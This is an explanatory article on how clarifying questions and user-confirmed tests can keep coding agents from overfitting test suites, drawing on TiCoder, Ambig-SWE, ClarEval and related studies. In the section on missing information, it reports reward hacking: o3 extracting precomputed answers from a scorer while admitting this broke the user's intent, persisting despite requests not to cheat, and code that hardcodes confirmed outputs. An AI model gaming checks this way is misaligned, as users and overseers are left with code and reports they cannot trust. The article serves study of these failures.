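# Interactive intent clarification as a safeguard against coding agents overfitting tests

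## Tests, intended behavior and the gap between them

In interactive intent clarification, a system that writes code checks with its user what the code should do. It may ask a question in ordinary language or propose a test for the user to accept or reject. Lahiri, Fakhoury and colleagues (2022) developed an early version at Microsoft Research in *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization*, when language models mostly suggested a few lines at a time for a programmer to review. Coding agents have since taken on much longer tasks. These are language models that use tools to write, run and revise code over many steps with little human input, often until a set of tests passes.

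A test is an executable check, in the simplest case one input with its expected output. A program's intended behavior is what the user wants it to do on every input and in every use that matters to them, whether or not anyone has written it down. Code overfits the tests when it passes the available ones but departs from the intended behavior elsewhere, whether by accident or through a deliberate shortcut. Clarifying intent with the user is one proposed safeguard against this.

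### How an agent works toward a test

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop that runs Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The software around the model, called the harness, assembles a prompt from the user's request, standing instructions and a list of available tools. The model responds with either a message to the user or a request for a tool call, such as a shell command. If it requests a tool call, the harness runs it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This can repeat for hundreds of tool calls before the model produces a message and control returns to the user.

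In a programming task, many of those calls run tests. The model edits a file, then the harness runs the test suite and adds a report of any failures to the prompt for the next edit. The user sees none of this unless they choose to watch, so for most of the cycle the test results are the closest thing the agent has to an evaluation of its work.

The agent's closing message can also be a question, as Bolin notes, so clarification needs no special mechanism. The user's answer is added as text to the conversation history in the next prompt, alongside the original request and the old test reports. Its effect on the code depends on how the model uses it.

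### One request, two readings

*Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a function that removes duplicates from a list of integers. Given [1,2,3,2,4], the function could keep one copy of each number and return [1,2,3,4], or drop every number that occurs more than once and return [1,3,4]. According to Lahiri, a typical model writes a one-line function that keeps one copy. That function looks plausible but is wrong for a user who wanted the repeated numbers dropped, and it will still pass any tests the agent writes from the same interpretation of the request.

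The request is underspecified, meaning that several programs with different behavior satisfy it. The agent resolves the ambiguity in one exchange by showing the user a test that expects the output [1,3,4] for the input [1,2,3,2,4], which the user accepts. It is now a user-confirmed test, meaning that the user has seen it and accepted it as matching the intended behavior. Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024) tried out a system called TiCoder with programmers in *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation*. In TiCoder, the user can also mark a test as undefined if the program doesn't have to handle its input.

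The function that keeps one copy fails the confirmed test, so the agent has to replace it. But the intended program is not the only one that passes:

| Program | [1,2,3,2,4] | [5,5,5,6] | [3,1,2,2] |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep one copy of each number | [1,2,3,4] | [5,6] | [3,1,2] |
| Drop every number that repeats (intended) | [1,3,4] | [6] | [3,1] |
| Drop every number that repeats, then sort | [1,3,4] | [6] | [1,3] |
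| Drop numbers that occur exactly twice | [1,3,4] | [5,5,5,6] | [3,1] |
| Return [1,3,4] for this one input, otherwise keep one copy | [1,3,4] | [5,6] | [3,1,2] |

Every program below the first row returns the user's confirmed answer on the confirmed input. The sorting program does so because that answer happens to be in ascending order, and the "exactly twice" program because 2 happens to occur twice. Either could be an honest mistake. The program in the last row is different in kind because it hardcodes the confirmed answer and applies the rejected reading to every other list, so the user's answer affects its output only on the confirmed input.

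In a large program, the shortcut can take far less work than the intended program. The last row looks contrived because this function is so short that the intended program is about as easy to write.

### Missing information, and working toward the check

The example shows two different ways that code can pass the tests but miss the intended behavior. One arises before the user answers, when the agent lacks information. Nothing in the request favors [1,3,4], so a more skilled agent would know no more. Lahiri holds that the user is the only authority on whether a specification is correct, because the intent exists nowhere else.

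Such gaps are common in real projects. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team (2026), which develops Alibaba's language models, studied programming tasks built from past changes to public software projects. The team points out that the purpose of a change may depend on offline discussions, old project conventions or maintainers' expectations, and that the written instruction preserves only part of these. People may also be unable to state their intent in full until a counterexample shows them what they left out.

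In the table's last row, by contrast, the agent has the information but still writes incorrect code, because it writes the code to pass the check. Researchers usually call this reward hacking, which means raising a measured score in ways that do not serve the goal the score stands for. Some of the clearest examples come from *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. METR asked o3, an OpenAI model of that year, to write fast numerical code. o3's program searched the running process for the correct answer, which the scoring system had already computed, and returned it.

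Misunderstanding does not explain all such cases. After o3 had produced one plan of this kind, METR asked it ten times whether the plan adhered to the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. On some other tasks, it reliably answered that its actions did fit. METR also ran one optimization task 20 times under each of several prompts. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), an overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reprints the results. o3 planned to reward hack in 80 percent of runs with the original prompt, 80 percent with an added request not to cheat, and 95 percent with a request to use only methods the designer likely intended. The difference between 80 and 95 percent means little with 20 runs per prompt, but stating the intention brought no visible improvement.

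This evidence concerns a model from 2025, and a general request for honest methods is much less specific than a confirmed test. But it shows that an agent can have the relevant information and still write the wrong code. The problem persists in newer models. Rogero finds that their exploits have become more sophisticated, though studies disagree on whether more capable models use them more often.

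Agents can also work toward the check in less blatant ways. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave agents complete written specifications for 30 large programs, along with tests that each covered a single feature. When asked for a SQL database, agents often wrote a separate handler for each type of clause. Each handler passed its own test, but the database failed on queries that combined clauses, which the specification required it to support. Zhao and colleagues do not consider this deliberate. The agents built what the tests exercised, one piece at a time, and never built the parts those pieces needed to share.

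Clarification directly addresses missing information. Whether it also helps with the other cause is an open question, but one finding suggests it might. The Qwen Team's automated review of one of its models flagged overfitting to visible tests in 30 percent of runs. Those runs succeeded 52 percent of the time, compared with the model's average of 60 percent. The agent may be falling back on the tests when it cannot find the real fix. If it is stuck because the request was vague, a clear answer could make the shortcut unnecessary. However, the figures show only a correlation, and hard tasks could produce the same pattern even when requests are clear.

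### Measuring the gap

To detect overfitting, researchers divide the tests. Visible tests are those that the agent can run, or whose results it sees, while it works. Held-out tests stay hidden from the agent and serve only to judge the finished code. The gap is the difference between the two pass rates:

gap = pass rate on visible tests − pass rate on held-out tests

A "compiler" in SpecBench that looked up stored answers to the visible tests passed 97 percent of them and none of the held-out ones, a gap of 97 percentage points.

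Researchers disagree about what a gap means. Zhao and colleagues treat any positive gap as a measure of reward hacking, including the database with its disconnected handlers. Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, object that ordinary programming errors also produce code that passes visible tests and fails hidden ones. They count a solution as reward hacking only when a second language model, the monitor, finds signs of an exploit, such as values copied from the visible tests into the code. The monitor's labels showed moderate to substantial agreement with human annotators' labels (a Cohen's kappa of 0.60 to 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). The narrower definition is better for asking why code failed, but the wider one may be more useful to someone who has to rely on the code.

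The gap also doesn't reflect misunderstandings that the test writer shares with the model, and these matter a good deal for clarification. Suppose whoever wrote the tests for the duplicates function assumed, like the model, that one copy should stay. The function would then pass both the visible and the held-out tests, so the gap would be zero, but the user would still have the wrong program. A small gap shows that the code generalizes from the visible tests to the held-out ones. It is evidence in favor of clarification only if the held-out tests match what the user meant. Even then, the held-out suite is finite, and Zhao and colleagues warn against taking a small gap as proof of correctness.

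### Who answers the questions

Experiments on clarification also need someone to answer the agent's questions. Many use a simulated user, a program or language model that replies in place of a person, drawing on a reference solution or the full task description. In *SWE-Clar* (2026), the coding agent receives incomplete requirements and questions a "client", another model that has the complete requirements. A third model reviews each reply for accuracy and scope before the agent sees it. The agent then writes the software, and acceptance tests score it. *ClarEval* (2026) uses a fixed, rule-based script rather than a model, derived from intents that human annotators recorded. The simulated user in *Asking What Matters* (2026) answers a single round of questions before coding starts.

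Simulated users make experiments cheap and repeatable, but they do not behave much like people. In *SWE-WhatIf*, Kim, Wu and Kim (2026) built a simulator from 89 recorded sessions between real users and coding agents, and had a language model rate how closely the simulator's replies matched what the users had written. On the original recordings, the simulator did better than the three rival simulators but scored only 53 out of 100 for single replies and 45 for three in a row. In about half of its replays, it asked for extra work that the real user had not requested, such as another review of the changes.

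For clarification, the larger difference between simulated and real users is probably what they know. A simulated user with the full requirements can answer any question they cover. A real user may never have considered whether to remove every copy of a number that occurs three times, may give the first answer that seems reasonable, or may be tired of being asked. Results with simulated users mostly show how much good answers can improve the code, not whether real users would give such answers.

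### Two positions

The case for clarification begins with where mistakes tend to happen. According to Lahiri, the misreadings that matter occur where different models or agents would write different code from the same prompt. A test aimed at one of those points takes little effort from the user and rules out a whole family of wrong programs. Once approved, it can stay with the project and catch later changes that break it. Lahiri does not claim that tests are enough, and places them at the low-effort end of a range of checkable specifications whose stricter forms cover every input. On this view, the user who confirms [1,3,4] has prevented the likely error, and the program with the stored answer is rarely a practical concern.

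The sceptical case is that a confirmed test becomes an ordinary visible test once it enters the agent's loop. Adding ten more makes the specification longer but still finite, so an agent that works toward the tests can pass all of them and still get the program wrong. The Qwen Team argues that training makes this worse, because a model trained on a proxy for intent learns to exploit the differences between the two. More tests do not reliably help, either. When Zhao and colleagues added tests of combined features to the visible suites, the gap shrank on some tasks and grew on others.

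Both sides accept that a finite set of tests cannot fully specify a program. They disagree about what causes most of the failures users encounter, and about whether an agent treats a confirmed answer as evidence of a general rule or as another check to pass. So far, each side's best evidence comes from conditions that favor its view. The interactive studies that Lahiri cites used short, self-contained functions, where the obvious risk is misreading the request and an agent gains little from a shortcut. The specifications in SpecBench state every requirement, so an agent has little to clarify. A fairer experiment would give an agent a long task with real gaps in the request, run it with and without the user's answers, and evaluate the code with held-out tests based on the full requirements.

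## How user-confirmed tests select among candidate programs

In TiCoder, a language model first writes many candidate programs, and the user's answers then determine which ones are kept. The sceptical case against confirmed tests concerns the opposite order, in which an agent writes or revises code with those tests in view. Lahiri and colleagues used Codex, an OpenAI code model distinct from the later coding agent of the same name, and *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation* added results for six more models.

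### Choosing which test to show

TiCoder works as follows:

1. The language model writes a set of candidate programs from the request and, separately, a set of tests. In the benchmark experiments it wrote 100 programs and 50 tests per problem.
2. TiCoder runs every test on every program and records the results.
3. It shows the user the test that splits the programs most evenly into those that pass and those that fail.
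4. If the user accepts the test, TiCoder discards every program that fails it. If the user rejects the test, TiCoder discards every program that passes it. If the user marks the test as undefined, all the programs stay.
5. TiCoder ranks the remaining tests again and asks another question, up to a set limit. It then returns the accepted tests and the surviving programs.

In a variant of step 4, the user also supplies the correct output, and TiCoder discards every program that returns anything else.

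To find the most even split, TiCoder gives each test a score:

score = min(passing, failing) / max(passing, failing)

Here "passing" and "failing" are the numbers of programs that pass and fail the test, leaving out programs that crash. The score is 1 for an even split and 0 when all the programs pass or all fail. If a test has score r, either answer from the user removes at least r/(1+r) of the programs counted, which is half for a score of 1 and a third for a score of 1/2. Five even splits in a row would cut 100 programs to about three.

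Both papers illustrate this with a problem from MBPP, a benchmark of short Python tasks. The request is for a function that returns true if a string contains sequences of lowercase letters joined with an underscore. The benchmark's reference solution accepts exactly two such sequences, but the request doesn't make this clear. Suppose the model has written three programs. Program A wrongly accepts a capital letter at the start and more than two sequences. Program B rejects the capital but still accepts more than two sequences, and Program C is correct.

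| Proposed test | A | B | C | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A string that starts with a capital returns true | passes | fails | fails | 1/2 |
| "aa_bb_cc" returns true | passes | passes | fails | 1/2 |
| "aa_bb" returns true | passes | passes | passes | 0 |

The tests with the capital letter and with "aa_bb_cc" tie, so TiCoder could show either. If it shows the one with the capital letter, the user rejects it, which eliminates A. The "aa_bb_cc" test then splits B and C evenly, and a second rejection leaves only C. If TiCoder had started with "aa_bb_cc", a single rejection would have eliminated both wrong programs. An ideal ranking would pick that test, as Lahiri and colleagues note, but such a ranking requires advance knowledge of which programs are wrong.

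Of the three tests, the user would accept only the "aa_bb" test, which scores zero because accepting it would eliminate no programs. The user often answers "no" to the most useful question. That answer removes programs but doesn't add a confirmed test to the project. Even so, the first test TiCoder proposed matched the intended behavior for 61 percent of MBPP problems and 73 percent of problems in HumanEval, another benchmark of short Python functions.

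The example also shows why the user's answers matter. TiCoder orders the surviving programs by how many of the proposed tests they pass. Before the user answers, this ordering would put A first because A passes all three tests, including the two wrong ones.

Some high-scoring questions don't eliminate any candidate programs. For one MBPP function that isn't defined on an empty list, the top-ranked test used an empty list. Of 80 distinct programs, 8 passed, 11 failed and 61 crashed, which gives a score of 8/11, or 0.73. The right answer was "undefined", so TiCoder discarded no programs.

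Still, the choice of question makes a large difference. Lahiri and colleagues compared asking about the test that split the candidate programs most evenly with asking about a random test. A simulated user answered from the reference solution. After one answer on MBPP, the program TiCoder ranked first was correct for 70.7 percent of problems with the chosen test and 63.2 percent with a random one. After five answers, it was correct for 85.9 and 71.9 percent. Five random questions therefore helped only slightly more than one chosen question. The same was true on HumanEval, where the top program was correct for 57.8 percent of problems after five random questions and 55.3 percent after one chosen question.

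### Mistakes that every candidate shares

The score depends entirely on disagreement among the candidates. If all 100 programs for the duplicates request keep one copy of each number, every program fails the test that expects [1,3,4] for [1,2,3,2,4]. That test scores zero, although it is the one test that would expose the misreading. TiCoder ranks it below any test on which the programs differ, such as one about an unusual input that the user may never need. If the user saw and accepted the test, TiCoder would discard all 100 programs and return an empty list, which would at least reveal the problem.

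The 2022 version added more tests by copying each one and replacing its expected output with outputs from the candidate programs. This gave the user better questions, but it can't help when all the candidates misread the request in the same way, because every output it adds is one that some candidate already produces.

Shared mistakes seem to be common. Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Correctness Without Oracles in LLM-Based Code Generation*, had 16 models write several programs for each problem and looked for inputs on which the programs differed. When two programs disagree, at least one must be wrong. The programs disagreed on only 69 percent of the MBPP problems where a model made errors, and 66 percent of those in HumanEval. On the rest, they behaved alike on the inputs tried even though some or all were wrong. Raising the number of programs from 10 to 50 increased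 detection by only eight percentage points.

These errors include ordinary bugs as well as misread requests, so a third is only a rough guide to how often TiCoder would fail to ask the right question. Drawing the candidates from several models may not solve the problem either, since *Reducing Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Code via Semantic Triangulation* (2025) points out that different models also tend to make the same errors. This weakens Lahiri's argument that the misreadings that matter occur where models would write different code. TiCoder can find those misreadings, but one that every model makes may matter just as much to the user.

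### Programmers' answers

The experiment in *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation* had 15 participants, six from industry and nine from academia. (Lahiri later wrongly described all 15 as professional developers.) Each participant worked on three short MBPP tasks, using a different assistant for each. One assistant listed five candidate programs. The other two first asked about two tests, then listed only the programs consistent with the answers. One of these asked participants to accept or reject each test, while the other showed only the input and asked for the output. Participants then judged which listed program, if any, was correct.

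| | No tests | Accept or reject | Supply the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments (share) | 0.40 | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| Reported cognitive load (0 to 100) | 45.5 | 28.0 | 29.5 |
| Time per task (seconds) | 328 | 284 | 254 |

Accepting or rejecting tests more than doubled the share of correct judgments (p = 0.001). The gain from supplying outputs was not statistically significant. Participants reported significantly less cognitive load with both kinds of question. Time did not differ significantly, so answering two questions apparently took people no longer than the time it saved them in reading code.

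The design favored TiCoder in some ways. Four of the five programs were faulty ones from GPT-3.5, and the fifth was the benchmark's own solution, so a correct program was always available. The researchers also picked tests that would catch one or two of the faulty programs, leaving participants who answered correctly with only three or four programs to inspect. The result is good evidence that tests help people recognize a correct program in a short list, but not that the model would have written one. With only 15 judgments per assistant, the size of the effect is also uncertain.

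Wrong answers had lasting effects because TiCoder does not restore discarded programs. One task asked for the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0. When the assistant proposed the correct output of 0 for [1,2,4,6], every participant who saw the test accepted it. When participants had to supply the output themselves, half answered 3. Once that answer had removed the correct program, the only correct judgment was that none of the remaining programs worked. The researchers suspect that some participants would also have accepted 3 if the assistant had proposed it. They recommend letting users skip a test when they are unsure.

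### What correct answers can add

For the larger benchmark evaluation, the researchers used a simulated user that always answered correctly. They therefore regard the results as an upper limit on what real users would achieve. Accuracy here is the percentage of problems for which TiCoder's top-ranked program passed the benchmark's hidden tests. The evaluation covered seven models on two benchmarks, for 14 rows in all, and these five show the range:

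| Model and benchmark | No answers | One accept-or-reject answer | Five accept-or-reject answers | Five answers with corrected outputs | Any correct program among 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-32k, MBPP | 67.13 | 81.56 | 83.70 | 85.79 | 87.35 |
| GPT-4-32k, HumanEval | 60.72 | 76.10 | 79.49 | 82.54 | 89.02 |
| code-davinci-002, HumanEval | 30.49 | 51.66 | 74.37 | 84.50 | 91.49 |
| CodeGen2.5-7B, MBPP | 28.32 | 50.27 | 69.58 | 80.42 | 84.74 |
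| CodeGen-6B, HumanEval | 11.41 | 15.32 | 29.56 | 48.12 | 43.55 |

The last column shows the highest accuracy TiCoder could reach. It can only return a program the model has already written, so no number of answers helps if all 100 programs are wrong. For GPT-4-32k on MBPP, this limit was about 20 points above the starting accuracy. The first answer produced 71 percent of that possible gain, and the next four added another 11 percent. Weaker models benefited more from later answers because their correct programs were harder to find among the wrong ones.

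Across all 14 rows of the paper's table, five accept-or-reject answers raised accuracy by an average of 26.3 percentage points, and five answers with corrected outputs raised it by 33.5. The abstract reports a higher average than the table supports. In the CodeGen-6B row, accuracy with corrected outputs exceeds the ceiling, which is impossible when selecting from a fixed pool, so at least one of those figures must be wrong or calculated differently.

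Some of the improvement comes from choosing among 100 programs, which a system can do without a user. Lahiri and colleagues compared TiCoder with CodeT, which favors programs that pass many tests and tests that many programs pass. On HumanEval, CodeT reached 58.5 percent with no user answers, slightly ahead of TiCoder's 55.3 percent with one, but TiCoder moved ahead after the second answer. On MBPP, TiCoder led after one answer, with 70.7 percent to CodeT's 63.7.

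"Correct" is also a limited standard here, since MBPP has only three hidden tests per problem.

### Selecting with a test, or showing it to the model

A confirmed test can also go into the prompt before the model writes any code. *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation* tried this with GPT-4-32k. On MBPP, adding one test to the prompt raised accuracy from 67.13 to 78.26 percent, and adding all of the problem's tests raised it to 80.88 percent. TiCoder reached 81.56 percent after one accept-or-reject answer. On HumanEval, TiCoder reached 76.10 percent, compared with 70.39 percent when all the tests were in the prompt.

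Each method had an advantage in this comparison. TiCoder could choose from 100 programs, while the prompted model's accuracy is for a single attempt. But the prompt contained all the tests the benchmark uses for grading, and the model still failed at least one of them on about 19 percent of MBPP problems and 30 percent of HumanEval problems.

Given five attempts, the prompted model wrote at least one passing program for 91.58 percent of MBPP problems, compared with 87.35 percent for GPT-4-32k in 100 attempts without the tests. Tests in the prompt can evidently lead a model to programs it would otherwise rarely or never write. But because the programs were graded on the same tests, the result doesn't establish whether they follow the intended rule or only handle the listed cases.

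Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *Do Code Language Models Follow Tests?*, graded programs on new inputs instead. They gave each model an ambiguous request and three example inputs, once with outputs that followed one rule and once with outputs that followed another. One of their 20 pairs of rules matched the two readings of the duplicates request. A model succeeded only if both of its programs followed the right rule on the new inputs. Across five models, success rates ranged from 11.1 to 65.8 percent.

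The two best models wrote correct programs for both rules every time when the request stated the rule in words, but they often failed to infer the rule from examples. The better one, Qwen3.8-27B, followed the less common reading in 70 percent of cases when the outputs called for it, compared with 21 percent when it was given only the inputs. The examples therefore influenced the model but didn't always override its usual reading. These were fairly small models with their reasoning mode switched off, and they had one attempt and couldn't run the tests. A coding agent would at least detect that its program had failed an example, though it could respond by patching only that case.

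Liang and colleagues also examined whether the tests that catch the most wrong programs are the best ones to put in a prompt. For 180 tasks, they compared sets of three tests that caught many wrong programs with sets that caught few. On a separate collection of wrong programs, the stronger sets caught 30.3 percentage points more. When placed in the prompt, the stronger sets changed the accuracy of the generated code by between −0.6 and +1.1 points, which is indistinguishable from no effect. Most of the wrong programs were artificial edits of correct ones, so the 30-point advantage may not hold for the mistakes models make. But the experiment suggests that a good distinguishing test, one on which candidate programs give different outputs, is much more useful for choosing between programs than for guiding a model as it writes one.

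### Newer systems

TiCoder's experiments used only models from 2023 or earlier, so its accuracy figures are now mainly of historical interest. Newer systems still select from a pool of candidate programs but change the questions or who answers them.

*Choose, Don't Label* (Barnaby, Ding et al., 2026) presents Socrates, a tool that asks multiple-choice questions about how a program should behave. For a program that transforms tables, it might ask whether several rows for the same user should become one row per user, one row per user and date, or stay as they are. Socrates groups the candidate programs by behavior and looks for a question that makes the largest group as small as possible, so that any answer removes many programs. With two groups, this means aiming for an even split, as TiCoder does. Socrates also penalizes questions that are complicated to read.

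Eighteen computer science students answered 88.5 percent of the multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with 64.1 percent when they had to supply the output for a given input. TiCoder's participants also made mistakes when supplying outputs. The study did not include accept-or-reject questions, which had worked best in TiCoder's experiment.

The benchmark results are more revealing about overfitting. Barnaby and colleagues ran 157 tasks with a simulated user who always answered correctly and a pool of candidate programs that always included the correct one. Socrates found the correct program in every task. Older methods, which chose their questions from a fixed set of inputs, found it in 76 to 78 percent of tasks with tables and structured data, and in 85.5 percent of tasks with images. Most of their failures occurred because the surviving programs agreed on every input in the set,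 so the method picked one at random, and that program behaved differently from the correct one on other inputs. These failures occurred even though no program was designed to exploit the questions.

*ExPairT-LLM* (Yuviler and Drachsler-Cohen, 2025) replaces the user with a language model, which compares two sets of outputs at a time and chooses the one that better fits the request. The candidate whose outputs win the most comparisons goes forward. The model then looks for inputs on which the remaining programs differ, and the system runs the programs to check. On four benchmarks, the success rate was on average 13 percent higher than that of the best earlier selection method. This approach can catch programs that contradict a clear request. But if the request allows two readings, the model's choice between them is another guess about what the user wants. Like Socrates, the system also assumes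 that the pool contains a correct program.

### Programs written before the tests

Unlike an agent's usual loop, TiCoder returns only programs from the first batch of samples, which the model wrote before the user had confirmed anything, so none of them could have been fitted to the user's answers. A model that had never seen the confirmed output [1,3,4] would have no reason to hardcode it. Passing a confirmed test is therefore evidence about a program's general behavior, much as passing a held-out test would be. The strength of this evidence depends on the number of candidates and the number of answers, because in a large pool some wrong programs, such as the one that also sorts its result, will pass by luck.

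The survey *Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models* (2026) separates using tests to select among candidate programs from putting tests in the prompt or using failed tests to guide revisions. Coding agents mostly rely on revisions guided by failed tests. In *A Theoretical Analysis of Test-Driven Code Generation*, Menet, Hersche and colleagues (2026) find that ambiguity in the task description limits what this feedback can achieve, and that the feedback cannot remove the resulting loss. A user can reduce the ambiguity itself by answering a clarifying question.

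An agent could avoid fitting its code to the user's answers by writing many complete programs before asking any questions, but Lahiri notes that this becomes expensive for large blocks of code or tasks with several functions. On a long task, an agent is more likely to build one program and keep revising it. Any revision made after seeing a confirmed test may be fitted to that test, so passing the test is then much weaker evidence of how the program behaves on other inputs.

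## How clarifying questions supply missing requirements

A clarifying question in ordinary language asks the user for a rule instead of a judgment on one input. For the duplicates function, an agent could ask whether to keep one copy of each repeated number or drop every copy. The answer "drop every copy" applies to every list and contains no output the agent could hardcode. Clarification helps only if the agent notices that the request is underspecified, asks for the missing requirement and then writes code that follows the answer. Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Ambig-SWE*, tested how well coding agents do each of these.

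### Real issues with the details removed

Ambig-SWE builds on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 issues (bug reports and feature requests) from 12 public Python projects. The agent receives an issue and the project's code, then writes a patch (a set of changes to that code). The benchmark checks the patch by running tests from the change that originally resolved the issue. Human annotators had already filtered out issues that gave too little information to solve.

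Vijayvargiya and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to summarize each issue so that the summary conveyed the general problem but left out what a coding agent would need to solve it. The median summary kept 3 percent of the entities named in the original. Real issues that are vague tend to contain more code snippets, error messages and file references than these summaries did, although some are just as bare. One, from the mathematics library SymPy, says little more than that a certain function needs ASCII printing.

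Each agent worked under three conditions. In the full-information condition, it received the original issue and the developers' discussion. In the hidden condition, it received only the summary and couldn't ask questions. In the interactive condition, it received the summary and could question a simulated user, also GPT-4o. The simulated user had the full issue, the developers' discussion and the paths of the files that needed changing. If the answer wasn't in this material, it replied that it didn't have the information.

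The six models were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Claude Haiku 3.5, and the open-weight models Qwen 3 Coder, Deepseek-v2 and Llama 3.1 70B.

### Noticing that something is missing

An agent can fail to ask when a request is incomplete, or interrupt a user who has already given enough information. To measure both errors, Vijayvargiya and colleagues gave agents either a full issue or a summary, chosen at random, along with one of three instructions about asking questions. In the neutral instruction, they told the agent to ask if anything was unclear. In the moderate one, they told it to check carefully for missing details before starting, and in the strong one, they told it that its success depended on having all the relevant information.

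Each cell below shows the percentage of summaries on which the agent failed to ask, followed by the percentage of full issues on which it asked unnecessarily.

| Model | Neutral | Moderate | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44 / 8 | 42 / 10 | 18 / 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 81 / 0 | 9 / 24 | 10 / 36 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 97 / 0 | 90 / 2 | 66 / 6 |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 |
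| Deepseek-v2 | 31 / 30 | 83 / 8 | 94 / 4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57 / 46 | 9 / 95 | 6 / 93 |

Only the two Sonnet models got more than 80 percent of these decisions about whether to ask right, and each needed a different instruction. Qwen 3 Coder never asked. Llama asked about almost everything once it was encouraged to ask, and Deepseek-v2 asked less as the encouragement grew stronger. This was also an easy version of the problem because the summaries looked nothing like the full issues, whereas a real request may contain plenty of detail and omit one important fact.

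An agent's confidence in its code won't reveal such an omission, because an agent that has misread the duplicates request can still be right that its function keeps one copy of each number. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) therefore has agents rate their doubt about the request separately from their confidence in the next action. On its scale from 0 to 1, a score of 0 means that the request allows exactly one correct solution, and 0.5 means that the agent would be guessing at a preference the user probably has. The agent must ask when its score is above a set threshold. The paper reports better results than existing methods on several benchmarks. But the same model reads the request and rates the doubt, so the score is likely to be low when the model never considers the other reading. TiCoder can similarly miss a mistake that all its candidate programs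 share.

Some omissions don't affect the result. In *LHAW*, Scale Labs (2026), the research arm of the data company Scale AI, removed details from tasks and ran agents on the altered versions. It compared the runs' final states and sorted the 285 altered tasks into those where the omission was critical to the outcome, those where outcomes diverged, and those where the omission was harmless. An ideal agent would ask only about omissions that affect the result, but it has to identify them without seeing the complete task.

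Edwards and Schuster (2026), in *Ask or Assume?*, argue that current agents are largely optimized for working alone, so their system uses separate agents to detect missing information and write code. They compared it with a single agent instructed to check for missing information at every turn. On an underspecified version of SWE-bench Verified, using Claude Sonnet 4.5, the system with separate agents resolved 69.40 percent of issues, and the single agent resolved 61.20 percent. Both could question the user, so access to answers doesn't explain the 8.2-point difference, though extra computation might explain some of it. Edwards and Schuster also report that their system asked little on simple tasks and more on complex ones, and that it closed the gap with agents that had the full specification.

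*CONTRA* (2026) reports less favorable results with newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on another benchmark of unclear requests. Agents often failed to ask necessary questions, both when simply instructed to ask and when using Edwards and Schuster's method. CONTRA's own method had the highest F1 score, which penalizes both missed and needless questions, with all four models tested. Its developers have an interest in showing that it outperforms a rival method, but the results suggest that noticing when a request is unclear is still a problem for models much stronger than those in Ambig-SWE.

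Unclear instructions can lead to more than wrong code. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tested Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode on 69 families of tasks in deploying and running software. The agents acted on the wrong target mainly because the instructions didn't make clear what to act on. Cues about how much damage an action could do had only a weak effect on their behavior.

### Asking for the missing fact

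A clarifying question is useful when the answer affects the code, the agent can't find it alone, and the user knows it. Agents in Ambig-SWE often asked questions that failed one of these conditions. One summary described a documentation feature in Astropy, an astronomy library, that didn't work for properties, a kind of class member. Llama asked about workarounds, but the simulated user had no information about them. Haiku asked where the code was and received a file path that it could have found by searching. Deepseek-v2 asked how the feature worked and was told that it relied on a check that fails for properties, which nearly identifies the bug.

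Deepseek-v2 more often asked about implementation details that the user didn't know, while the Sonnet models tended to explore the code first and then ask about the expected behavior or the exact failure.

*ClarEval* examines this step more closely on short programming problems. For each of 750 problems, GPT-4o wrote three unclear versions, and three senior engineers reviewed them:

- With a missing goal, the description keeps the context but omits what the program is meant to achieve.
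- With missing premises, it omits technical constraints, such as a requirement to sort a list in descending order.
- With ambiguous terminology, it replaces a precise term with a vague one, such as "clean up".

The request to "remove duplicates" belongs to the last group because it sounds complete. *ClarEval* finds this type the hardest for most agents, probably because nothing in the wording shows that a requirement is missing.

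Eleven agents then questioned a scripted user and, by the end of the conversation, had recovered between 38.5 percent (CodeLlama-70B) and 95.1 percent (GPT5-Coder) of the missing premises. Three of the agents used versions of GPT-5 but recovered 39.6, 74.8 and 95.1 percent. The software and instructions around a model may therefore affect its questions as much as the model does, though differences between the three versions may also have contributed to the gap.

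Every task in the *ClarEval* benchmark was unclear and every agent was told to seek clarification, so an agent that always asks would not be penalized. The agents' high scores for first questions therefore can't support the paper's conclusion that detecting ambiguity is largely solved on standard tasks. Ambig-SWE mixed complete requests with incomplete ones, and most of its agents couldn't tell them apart.

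In a separate *ClarEval* experiment, GPT-4o solved 8.94 percent of unclear problems in one attempt, compared with 89.02 percent once the ambiguity was resolved. Without clarification, it solved 6.71 percent of problems with ambiguous terms, 9.76 percent of those with missing goals and 10.37 percent of those with missing premises. The researchers supplied the clarifications directly, so the 80-point difference reflects perfect answers, and an agent that has to find the right question will gain less. The score without clarification is also low by design. Reviewers checked that each request was unsolvable without assumptions, and a short standalone problem has no surrounding project in which to look for clues.

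### Using the answer

Once the user replies, the agent must change its plan and apply the answer everywhere it matters. For this part of Ambig-SWE, Vijayvargiya and colleagues told the agents that details were missing and required them to ask questions, with a limit of three exchanges. Qwen 3 Coder ignored this instruction, so they added a phase in which it could only ask questions.

Every model resolved significantly more issues with answers to its clarifying questions than without them, a relative increase of up to 74 percent, but still resolved significantly fewer than when given the full issue.

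| Model | Resolved with answers (%) | As a share of its result with the full issue (%) | Resolved without file paths (%) | Resolved with file paths (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 62 | 89 | 60.82 | 67.24 |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 55 | not stated | 55.43 | 52.38 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 40 | up to 80 | 37.94 | 59.52 |
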